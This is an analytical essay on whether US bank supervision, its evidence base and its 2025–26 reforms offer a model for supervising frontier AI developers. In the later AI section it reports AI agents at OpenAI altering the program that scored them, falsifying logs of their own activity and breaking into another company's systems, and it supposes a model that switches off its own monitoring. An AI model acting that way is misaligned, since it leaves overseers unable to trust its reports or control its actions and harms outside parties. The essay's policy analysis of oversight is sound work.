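How much supervisors should care about process is now in dispute in the United States. Guynn and Williams tell Federal Reserve staff not to spend excessive time on procedures and documents that pose no material risk. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised similar standards in August 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

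When a bank corrects a weakness, the business unit makes the change, internal audit checks it, and supervisors decide whether they are satisfied. Under the 2025 manual, how far supervisors could rely on the auditors depended on how good the auditors were and how serious the problem was. For an ordinary finding, examiners could accept the work of an effective audit department after reviewing its papers. For an urgent finding, they might need to do further tests, and they had to do their own testing before lifting a requirement in an enforcement action. Guynn and Williams extend the reliance on effective auditors to all three cases. They also tell examiners to close a finding once the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the improvement lasts. If it doesn't, examiners can issue a new finding.

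### From a question to closure

Suppose examiners find that risk managers raised the hedge fund's limit without asking how much the fund had borrowed from other banks. Supervisors then have to decide how forcefully to respond. They have many options, and they can start with a severe one if the problem is bad enough.

| Response | Effect on the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Question in a meeting | Managers explain a decision and may reconsider it | No |
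| Supervisory observation | The bank hears about a shortcoming but does not have to act | No |
| Matter requiring attention | The bank must correct a weakness within a reasonable period | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must begin correcting a more serious weakness at once | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may face limits on mergers, new branches or new activities | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank agrees to correct several weaknesses, often under restrictions | No |
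| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | The bank has a legal duty to comply, and a breach can lead to fines, limits on growth or forced sales of assets | Usually |
| Removal of a manager or director | The person must leave and may be unable to work in banking again | Usually |
| Closure | The authority that licensed the bank shuts it, and the FDIC normally takes over | Yes |

The two kinds of "matter" are supervisory findings, formal notices that the bank must correct a weakness. Under Guynn and Williams's principles, a finding about safety requires a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, meaning substantially more than significant. If the hedge fund's collapse would cost the bank only a week's profit, supervisors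 might issue no more than an observation about the bank's careless approvals.

Examiners must also describe the weakness, and what the bank would look like without it, clearly enough for a typical employee to understand. Telling the bank to "strengthen limit governance" would be too vague. Here they might instead require risk managers to obtain a recent figure for the fund's total borrowing before raising its limit. If the bank had found the weakness itself and promptly begun a reasonable repair, supervisors would normally record an observation instead of a finding. Wills argues that supervision can reward openness with a lighter touch, as this rule does.

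Most cases stop at the lower levels. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 findings to the dozen or so largest firms it oversaw, or roughly 30 a year for each firm. In the same period, it issued only about 20 memoranda and similar confidential agreements, and about 20 formal actions. Only the formal actions have legal force, while the findings rest on supervisory practice. Banks still have good reason to comply with findings, since neglecting one can lead to stronger action.

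Correcting a weakness often takes a long time. The ordinary findings that the New York Fed issued and closed in those years stayed open for an average of 1.4 years, and the "immediate" ones for a year. Among those still open in November 2014, the immediate ones had been open for an average of 1.8 years, slightly longer than the ordinary ones. Some of the delay may come from supervisors. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that an inspector general found Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved the issues.

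Supervisors rarely use the upper levels, which can be very costly for a bank. In 2018, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it lifted the limit only in 2025. A limit like this gives every manager a reason to care about a failure of governance, even those who had no part in it. UK supervisors can also act on individuals before anything goes wrong, because a bank needs the supervisors' approval to fill its most senior posts.

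### Keeping supervision secret

The bank's customers would not normally hear about the dispute over hedge-fund limits unless it led to a formal action. Formal actions, such as written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines, are mostly public. Ratings, findings and memoranda of understanding are confidential supervisory information, which the bank may not publish without permission.

This secrecy makes it easier for banks to be candid. Supervisors ask for trading positions, customers' debts and records of internal arguments, and a bank would resist far more if competitors or people suing it could read the same material. Confidentiality also protects the bank, because news of a poor rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure that supervisors wanted to avoid. And supervisors can raise a modest problem early without worrying that publicity will do more damage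 than the problem.

Confidentiality leaves outsiders barely able to judge the supervisors. On Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, economists acknowledge that information about supervision is often limited because it draws on banks' confidential information and because many supervisory actions are secret. Investors may go on trusting a bank whose directors know that supervisors think it is badly run. Officials who miss a danger, or who see it and do little, can escape criticism until the bank fails. The Federal Reserve now publishes some totals, such as the 121 findings outstanding at the eight largest banks at the end of 2025, an average of about 15 per bank, but the public cannot tell whether one bank accounts for half of them.

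## Does bank supervision reduce risk?

Supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would show heavily supervised banks failing more often and make supervision look harmful. Economists therefore look for cases in which some banks received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. Much of the best evidence comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, who can see confidential records but also work for the institution they are assessing.

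### Large banks in small districts

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) makes use of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. The staff of each district pay particular attention to its largest banks, and a bank with $20 billion in assets might be the third largest in one district but the eleventh largest in another. According to supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014, banks in roughly the top five of their district received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

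The economists matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks' share of troubled loans was 15 to 25 per cent lower, and their earnings varied about 60 per cent as much. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The economists estimated that banks with 20 per cent more supervisory hours had earnings that were 9 to 10 per cent less volatile, which protects a bank about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The gap between the two groups was widest during industry downturns.

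These results don't cover the largest banks, such as JPMorgan Chase, which has no similar but lower-ranked bank in another district. The largest bank that the economists could match had just under $100 billion in assets. Too few of the matched banks failed for them to study failure directly. They also could not rule out that being a big bank in a small district brings some other advantage, such as weaker competition. They had data on the hours supervisors worked, but not on what supervisors did in that time. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that attention from supervisors gives a bank's own risk managers more influence over its business units, but they could not test this.

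### The office that moved to Dallas

Savings and loan associations were lenders that specialised in mortgages. In September 1983, the regional body that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to cover almost 500 associations across 550,000 square miles. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

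*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) separates the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of regulation by studying federally chartered associations, which followed the same rules everywhere. It compares the roughly 170 federal associations in the region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. The unsupervised associations moved into riskier investments, such as commercial property and construction loans. By the end of 1985, these investments made up about 7 percentage points more of their assets than they otherwise would have. Over roughly two years, the unsupervised associations also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than those elsewhere.

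Seven percentage points more in risky loans was a lot for lenders with so little capital. An association with $100 million in assets would typically have had about $3.5 million of capital, so losing half of an extra $7 million in risky loans would have wiped out its capital. The associations' reported capital ratios rose slightly during these years, but only because they made heavier use of accounting devices such as goodwill. Without those devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. A regulator who relied on the reported ratios would have thought the associations were getting safer.

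Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, from how often similar investments led to failure in other regions, that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. Several findings count against the obvious rival explanation, the falling price of oil, on which Texas depended. Associations in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. And when 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other regions in early 1986 for a six-week campaign, the build-up of risky investments stopped.

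The episode also offers evidence about what kind of oversight works, because the savings industry divided oversight between two groups. Examiners who reported to Washington checked the accounts for technical breaches but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors who worked for the regional body could assess the loans and the managers, and press directors to change course. The resignations removed the supervisors and left most of the examiners, which suggests that judgement mattered more than checking. But examinations also fell by 28 per cent and often shrank to visits of less than a day, and Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) attribute the damage to the loss of both judgement and checking.

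The Dallas move shows what happens when supervision almost disappears from a weak, newly deregulated industry, but a legislature can't infer from it whether a bank that already has twenty supervisors would be safer with thirty.

### What extra hours buy

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, come closer to answering that question. They built a mathematical model of how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisors' time among the banking groups it oversees. To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of risk, they used three reasons why the hours spent supervising a bank might change when the bank's own condition had not: its rank in its district, trouble at other banks in the district that drew supervisors away, and the calendar, because some smaller banks have a full examination only every second year.

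They estimate that doubling a bank's supervisory hours cuts its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. Among 1,000 typical banks, about 30 would be in severe stress instead of 53. For banks with the two worst ratings, the reduction is 8 percentage points. They also find that a bank that is 10 per cent larger takes only about 6 per cent more work to supervise equally well.

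The estimate calls for some caution because it depends on the model's assumptions about what supervisors are trying to achieve. It also counts a failing rating as "severe stress", along with actual failure, so supervisors' own opinions partly determine their measured success. But the economists found similarly large effects with other measures, including outright failure and very low profits.

### Closing banks sooner

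*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of every US commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023 to study what supervisors do once a bank is in trouble. Supervisors' ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. As a bank approached failure, examinations more than doubled in frequency and length. Banks often had to correct their published accounts after an examination, and these corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

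To measure the effect of strictness, the economists used the fact that federal and state examiners take turns at some banks. Federal examiners tend to give lower ratings than state examiners to banks in the same condition. Chance largely determined which examiner was due when the 2008 crisis began. Supervisors were then so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, which gave an early visit from a strict examiner lasting effects.

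Banks that drew stricter examiners admitted more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, which nearly doubled the usual rate. In Dallas, by contrast, weaker supervision led to more failures. Timing probably explains the difference. Before a bank has made losses, supervision can discourage it from taking the risk. Once the losses exist, a strict supervisor makes the bank admit them and closes it before it can gamble on a recovery. Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision brought closure forward by about a year and reduced the cost to the insurance fund by about 9 per cent of the failed bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23 per cent. But these banks also lent less during the crisis, including in categories of loan with low default rates.

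Strictness that varies by examiner is also a problem for the banks. Tomy (2026), discussing this paper and another on supervisory ratings, asks how much of a rating reflects the individual examiner's discretion and how anyone could measure it. In a revised summary, Correia and colleagues emphasise that supervisors usually close a bank based on hard figures for its capital. But supervisors help to produce those figures by forcing the bank to recognise its losses.

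### What examiners missed in 2008

None of this prevented the financial crisis of 2008, partly because supervisors were short of staff. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend calculate that if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with about 50 per cent more supervisors, the number it had in 2014, banks would have been in distress about 10 per cent less often during the crisis and its immediate aftermath. That would have been a useful improvement, but most of the distress would have remained.

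Examining banks one at a time can miss the risk that many of them will sell the same assets at once, and extra staff would not fix this. Suppose ten banks each hold $30 billion of the same mortgage bonds. An examiner at one of them might correctly conclude that it could sell $10 billion of bonds in a bad month without much loss. But if all ten try to sell that much in the same month, the price of the bonds collapses, and every bank takes a loss that its examiner had good reason to think unlikely. Forced sales of mortgage investments did this kind of damage in 2008. Firms that the Federal Reserve did not supervise, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers, were also a source of danger.

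The horizontal reviews and stress tests that became central to US supervision after the crisis are partly an answer to this problem. From 2012, the Federal Reserve also coordinated its oversight of the largest banks nationally, and the share of supervisors' time spent on smaller banks fell by about half. According to Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, this shift made large banks safer but raised risk at small ones by more, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may well have been worthwhile anyway, because that average counts every bank equally, while the failure of a giant bank does far more harm than the failure of a small one.

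### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank was a mid-sized bank that served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, and it had invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers started to withdraw cash. On March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The state regulator closed the bank on March 10.

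In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published an unusually critical review of its own work as the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank. The review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had already criticised most of the problems that caused the failure, but they gave the bank much better ratings than the criticism in their letters suggested.

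| Subject | What supervisors had told the bank | Rating in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The risk-management programme was not effective (three findings, May 2022) | Deficient |
| Liquidity | Practices were below expectations, with basic shortcomings (six findings, November 2021) | Satisfactory |
| Capital | Models of interest-rate risk were unreliable (one finding, November 2022) | Satisfactory, the top grade |

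The August 2022 downgrade for governance was the first that supervisors had given the bank since at least 2017. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding. The draft is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed.

### Ignorance, delay or paperwork?

People draw opposite lessons from Silicon Valley Bank's collapse because supervision can fail in different ways. Supervisors may not know about a danger, may know about it and fail to act, or may be busy with documents while the main risk grows.

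Supervisors' ignorance explains part of this case. They did not regard interest rates as a material risk to the bank until late 2022, so they never examined them thoroughly. A standard measure made the bank's deposits look stable because it didn't show how many were large, uninsured and held by customers who talked to one another. Few people had expected any bank to lose a quarter of its deposits in a day. Supervisors also spent more than 40 per cent fewer hours on the bank in 2020 than in 2017, partly because of the pandemic, while it was growing rapidly.

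Supervisors' delay explains more of it. The bank had been breaking its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to a breach by changing an assumption in the model, without reducing the risk. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in this area from 2020 on, but at first raised them only as advice. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. That broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". A new supervisory team had taken over in 2021 and hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had just rated highly. In February 2023, staff named the bank to the Federal Reserve's Board as an example of serious risk.

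Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in these years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this. But in 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers at the time would not pursue it. (Whether politicians or banks had captured the supervisors is a separate question.)

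There is less evidence that paperwork distracted supervisors from the bank's finances. The review does not conclude that it did, and the findings on liquidity and interest rates concerned the risks that caused the bank to fail. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank's directors often treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise when they should have treated them as warnings about risk. A bank can resolve a finding by writing a better policy without changing the bonds it holds. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) made a related point, recommending that supervisors of large banks balance forward-looking risks with relevant financial indicators.

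Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Supervisors who don't know enough need more information, time or expertise. Those who know about a problem but hesitate to act need deadlines, or political backing when they act early. The paperwork explanation is the only one that gives a reason to examine processes less.

### The turn towards material financial risk

US bank regulators have acted mainly on the paperwork explanation. In March 2025, President Trump named Michelle Bowman as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Fortune (2025) reported that federal regulators were rolling back rules across the financial industry at the time. In October, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of processes and documents. When it published the instructions in November (Federal Reserve, 2025), Bowman said the aim was to sharpen supervision, not narrow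 it.

The April 2026 version from Guynn and Williams went further and set a higher bar for findings. Examiners who issue a finding about safety must have enough evidence to make their estimate of the likely harm plausible. The quality of a bank's management must not count for more than other components in its overall rating. The memo also encourages banks to report examiners who depart from the principles. In *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine judged that the changes, on balance, favoured the banks in both procedure and substance.

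The other two federal bank regulators put similar ideas into a binding rule. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice must be imprudent by generally accepted standards to count as unsafe or unsound. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Examiners may still record lesser weaknesses in policies and procedures as observations. The rule took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A future vice chair could therefore reverse the Federal Reserve's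 guidance more easily than the other agencies could repeal their rule.

Supporters of the rule said in public comments that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. They also objected that supervisors had been making policy in private, one bank at a time, when it should have gone through public rulemaking. The complaint about box-ticking is plausible even without these comments. An examiner can easily show that a document is missing, but a judgement that a bank is betting too heavily on interest rates is hard to prove and may be wrong, so examiners who fear a challenge have good reason to cite the missing document instead.

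Opponents answered that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now improve their results at the expense of their controls. Some added that in 2008, rules had failed to keep up with rapid changes in banks' products. The OCC and FDIC replied that opponents had not shown a link between weak procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not match the agencies' experience. They cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

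This is an odd use of the case, because the bank's habit of breaking its limits and then adjusting its model was a failure of process that was visible well before the losses. The 2023 review, led by Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, also contains the most serious objection to the reforms. It blamed a higher burden of proof for slowing supervisors down, and the new standards formally raise that burden. Under them, an examiner in 2021 would have had to show a significant probability of significant harm from rising interest rates while rates were still close to zero.

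The reforms might also have helped. Guynn and Williams count harm as significant if an estimated loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised when its assets are measured at fair value, roughly what they would sell for today. Once rates rose in 2022, that test would have drawn attention to the fall in the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, which its ordinary capital figures largely hid. So under the new standard, supervisors might have made a stronger finding in late 2022, but a weaker one, or none, in 2021.

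In October 2026, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Federal Reserve was reorganising supervision into five regions and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Larger regions could help if they make it easier to send staff where they are needed, since Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend found that uneven staff shortages across districts added to risk. The higher thresholds look more doubtful. When the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in 2018, it delayed closer scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

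### The missing comparison

The studies are better evidence for supervision in general than for supervision by process. They measure how many hours supervisors spent, whether there were any supervisors, and how strict they were. None of them compares banks whose examiners concentrated on limits, reporting lines and internal audit with similar banks whose examiners concentrated on the loans themselves. US agencies formally began to assess banks' risk management in 1995, so they used a mixture of both approaches for most of the period that Hirtle and colleagues studied. The results suggest that the mixture did some good, but they can't show which part of it worked.

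Bank supervisors can also check a process against financial results. If a tenth of a bank's loans are going bad, supervisors can see that its risk committee is failing, even if the committee looks excellent on paper. Most of the successes in these studies depended on such figures, especially when supervisors forced banks to admit losses. Where no comparable figure exists, a supervisor would have to rely more on the process itself, and the banking research offers little guidance on how well that works.

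The reforms since 2025 may eventually provide the missing comparison, because examiners across the whole industry are shifting their focus from processes to financial risks. But Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks did better mainly in bad times, so several calm years under the new approach would be only weak evidence about its effects.

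## Is a frontier AI developer enough like a bank for the comparison to hold?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets three conditions for supervision: no other form of regulation can do the job, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the aim. None of these mentions banks, and an AI developer could meet all three without resembling one. But governments have little experience supervising AI developers, so most of the evidence that supervision could work comes from banking, and it applies only as far as the two industries are alike.

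### Does AI pass Wills's test?

Other forms of regulation leave gaps. Fixed rules go out of date, and liability applies only after harm has occurred. Wills adds that supervisors could learn about new abilities that a developer has discovered but not announced. Still, a legislature can combine several weaker approaches. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing, a government power to block releases, security standards and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Nobody knows how much danger would remain under such a package, so it is easier to show that supervision would help than that it is necessary.

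Whether preventing catastrophes justifies the danger of giving officials discretion depends on how likely the catastrophes are. Preventing an engineered pandemic would justify wide discretion. But Wills himself calls many of the risks speculative, especially the most serious ones, whereas arbitrary and overzealous officials are a familiar problem. His answer is to have supervisors first collect information and spread good safety practices among developers, and delay releases or revoke licences only if they find serious risks. That would make an unnecessary regime less burdensome, although officials could still misuse the stronger powers.

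The argument is weakest on whether supervision could work, because someone with full access to a developer may still not recognise a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A government supervisor would probably have known those systems less well than the engineers.

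### Five conditions for close supervision

Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work, asks why governments watch some industries so closely. By his account, only finance and nuclear power are watched so closely that a dedicated team monitors each company continuously. He finds five conditions that make this worthwhile or feasible: companies game fixed rules, they are hard to understand, their condition can change quickly, accidents are very damaging, and there are few companies to watch. He thinks AI broadly meets these conditions, but warns that historical accident may also explain the existing regimes.

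Banks have a long record of gaming rules. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, gives the example of credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer money on request. The first international capital rules required capital only for lines longer than a year, so banks wrote many lines that lasted just under a year. After 2008, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines, and some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so regulators need someone inside the bank to spot them.

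AI developers also have large financial incentives to game the rules, but Bennett says he is unsure what makes an industry prone to gaming. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 altered the program that scored them and falsified the logs of their own activity. Bank examiners face bankers who may hide bad loans, but an AI supervisor would also have to guard against tampering by the model under examination, and so would need records that the model cannot edit.

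The technology is also hard to understand, even for the people who test it. Albert Ziegler's team at the security company XBOW evaluates unreleased models from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. He says outside testing can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may also need to see the model's instructions, tools, permissions and security controls, and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that nobody tested. The need for this information supports giving supervisors wide access, but the risk of untested conditions limits how much safety they could promise the public.

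The pace has increased since 2025, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicted that the few companies at the frontier would do only one or two major training runs a year. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Several releases can come from one training run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a Federal Reserve examination can take four and a half months from the review of its plan to the final letter. An AI supervisor working to that timetable might send its findings about a model after the developer had replaced it. This speed is a good reason both to prefer continuous monitoring to occasional inspections and not to copy the banking timetable.

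Bennett assumes that AI accidents could do about as much damage as financial or nuclear ones. Some insiders think far worse is possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Ziegler, however, says that in his own work he has not seen the catastrophic mix of concealment and unprecedented ability that people fear. Economists can estimate the cost of a banking crisis from past ones, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so whether this condition is met depends heavily on whose judgement the legislature trusts.

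The number of companies is the easiest condition to check. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants and the eight banking groups that the Federal Reserve supervises most closely. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a similar number: the four laboratories whose leaders spoke publicly in September 2026 about slowing down, plus Microsoft. If six developers each had about 22 supervisors, as the New York Fed's largest banks did in 2014, the government would need about 130 supervisors. That is manageable, but the total leaves out developers that spend less and whose models are dangerous without being at the frontier. Bennett expects frontier abilities to become cheaper to reproduce, and suggests lighter supervision for smaller companies if their number grows.

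### What banks get in return

A bank accepts supervision in exchange for certain benefits. The government gives it a charter, which is permission to operate as a bank, and insures its deposits so that customers feel safe leaving money there. The central bank will also lend to it when it runs short of cash.

Supervisors originally got much of their power from these privileges. Tarullo recounts that early supervisors had few other legal tools, so they relied on threats to close a bank, revoke its deposit insurance or refuse it a loan. The privileges also help to justify supervision. Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is reckless, so it can take excessive risks with their money while the public backs it.

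AI developers receive nothing comparable to a bank's deposit insurance. Wills would instead make supervision a condition of training powerful models. A licence to train them would be valuable, and supervisors could threaten to revoke it. But developers can already train such models without a licence, so they would have more reason to resist supervision than a bank that wants deposit insurance.

Governments could offer a new bargain instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they opt into certification by government-authorised private bodies. This might attract developers, but it would weaken one of their reasons to be careful, much as deposit insurance does for banks. The certifiers would have to make up for the lost incentive. *Domestic frontier AI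 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. That would put more pressure on developers, at least if the government controls the supply of chips.

### Who bears the losses

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital. If its loans go bad, the first $8 billion of losses falls on its owners. Further losses fall on its creditors, including depositors who aren't fully insured, and on the deposit insurance fund. The bank's failure may also cause other banks to fail and leave sound businesses unable to borrow. But because the owners lose money first, they have good reason to want competent risk managers.

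An AI accident may hurt outsiders first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they compromised another company's systems as well as OpenAI's own. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the victims would have no connection to the developer, and the developer's own losses would depend on lawsuits, penalties and damage to its reputation. The public therefore has a stronger reason to intervene than it does with a bank. Supervisors would also have a harder job, because they rely on the company's managers to control risk first, and those managers would have less to lose from a mistake than a bank's managers would.

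Bank capital requirements are hard to adapt for AI developers because capital works by absorbing financial losses, and no reserve can absorb the escape of a pathogen or the theft of a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) defends adopting both buffers and stress tests from post-2008 financial regulation, provided that regulators translate them explicitly for AI. Stress tests might translate well, for instance as a drill in which several monitoring tools fail at once.

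### Models can cross borders

A large bank may operate in dozens of countries, but it needs each country's permission to take deposits there, and supervisors can close its local business. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets common standards that national authorities apply.

AI models are easier to move than banks. Someone who steals a model's weights can run a copy abroad, where the developer's supervisor has no authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Supervision could influence whether a developer publishes its weights, or make theft less likely, but it could not recall copies already made.

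Supervisors could make theft of model weights more likely, because their access would make them a target for hackers. A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to bank-style supervision of AI laboratories, objects that the US government is bad at keeping secrets from Chinese spies. Bennett would address this risk by having supervisors inspect models at the developer's offices without taking copies. This would protect the weights better, but supervisors' notes could still reveal where a company was vulnerable.

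A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better guide than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and backs them with expert reviews and consequences for failure. This is only a partial precedent, because the standards address illicit money passing through banks rather than the safety of the banks themselves. It helps that the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, but agreement between those two countries is difficult, and Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

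### AI has no capital ratio

Even bank regulators cannot measure danger directly. Tarullo observes that an inspector can measure a factory's pollution, but nobody can measure whether a bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Regulators therefore use capital and liquidity as substitutes. These are imperfect, as the credit lines showed, but regulators have agreed on how to define them and can revise them after seeing which banks fail.

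AI safety has no equivalent. In June 2026 the White House ordered a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that nobody had yet developed the benchmarks that would decide which models to review, and that the government might keep them secret.

Bank regulators have run into the same problem with the AI that banks use. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) explains that a bank's traditional credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors that a supervisor could read, whereas AI models change continuously and behave probabilistically. When US regulators revised their guidance on banks' risk models in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

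Supporters of supervision think the missing measure helps their case, because a legislature that doesn't know what to measure can't write a good rule, while supervisors can adjust as they learn. Bennett makes this argument, and banking history lends it some support. The federal government began supervising banks under an 1863 law but did not adopt a binding capital ratio until 1985. Until then, federal supervisors used judgement and, later, informal guidelines.

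Critics can answer that an official with no standard has only two options, checking paperwork or imposing personal judgement. Tarullo's account of banking partly supports both worries. He argues that in the 1960s, supervisors' decisions about individual banks effectively settled how much risk of failure society would accept in return for more lending. Rules now settle much of that, and he wants supervisors to stop banks from undermining those rules, without quietly making the rules stricter. An AI supervisor would be in the position of a bank supervisor in the 1960s, deciding for society how much danger to tolerate. Tarullo also finds that when agencies try to control their examiners by making the work more systematic, they can discourage judgement and burden banks with unnecessary demands.

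AEI's *Who will monitor the AI monitors and what should they watch* cites the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. Decisions under uncertainty depend on judgement built up through experience. If the dangers of AI are uncertain in this sense, removing the supervisor would leave that judgement to the developer, which knows more about its models but also profits from releasing them.

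The lack of a scale for measuring safety supports Wills's argument that fixed rules would fail. It also weakens his case that supervision would succeed, though by how much depends on the task. An official can discover without such a scale that a company deleted failed test runs, or that its heads of safety and research give incompatible accounts of the same decision. But she needs some standard to decide that a model that switches off its own monitoring 2 per cent of the time is too dangerous to use. The banking comparison is therefore a stronger argument for letting supervisors investigate than for letting them block a model in a close case. Supervisors who saw test results from several developers might also help create a measure, much as informal capital guidelines in banking came before binding rules.

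### The alternatives from aviation and medicine

Aviation certification and drug approval would give the public a clearer decision than bank supervision does. An official approves or rejects each product, and outsiders can see the result, whereas a bank's supervisory rating is confidential.

Amodei's June proposal took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, as its model. An outside body would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers, and there would be safeguards against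 political favouritism. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the office that issues driving licences in many US states.

Delay is a real problem with approval, because a drug-style review could easily outlast the usefulness of the model. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He also notes that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies.

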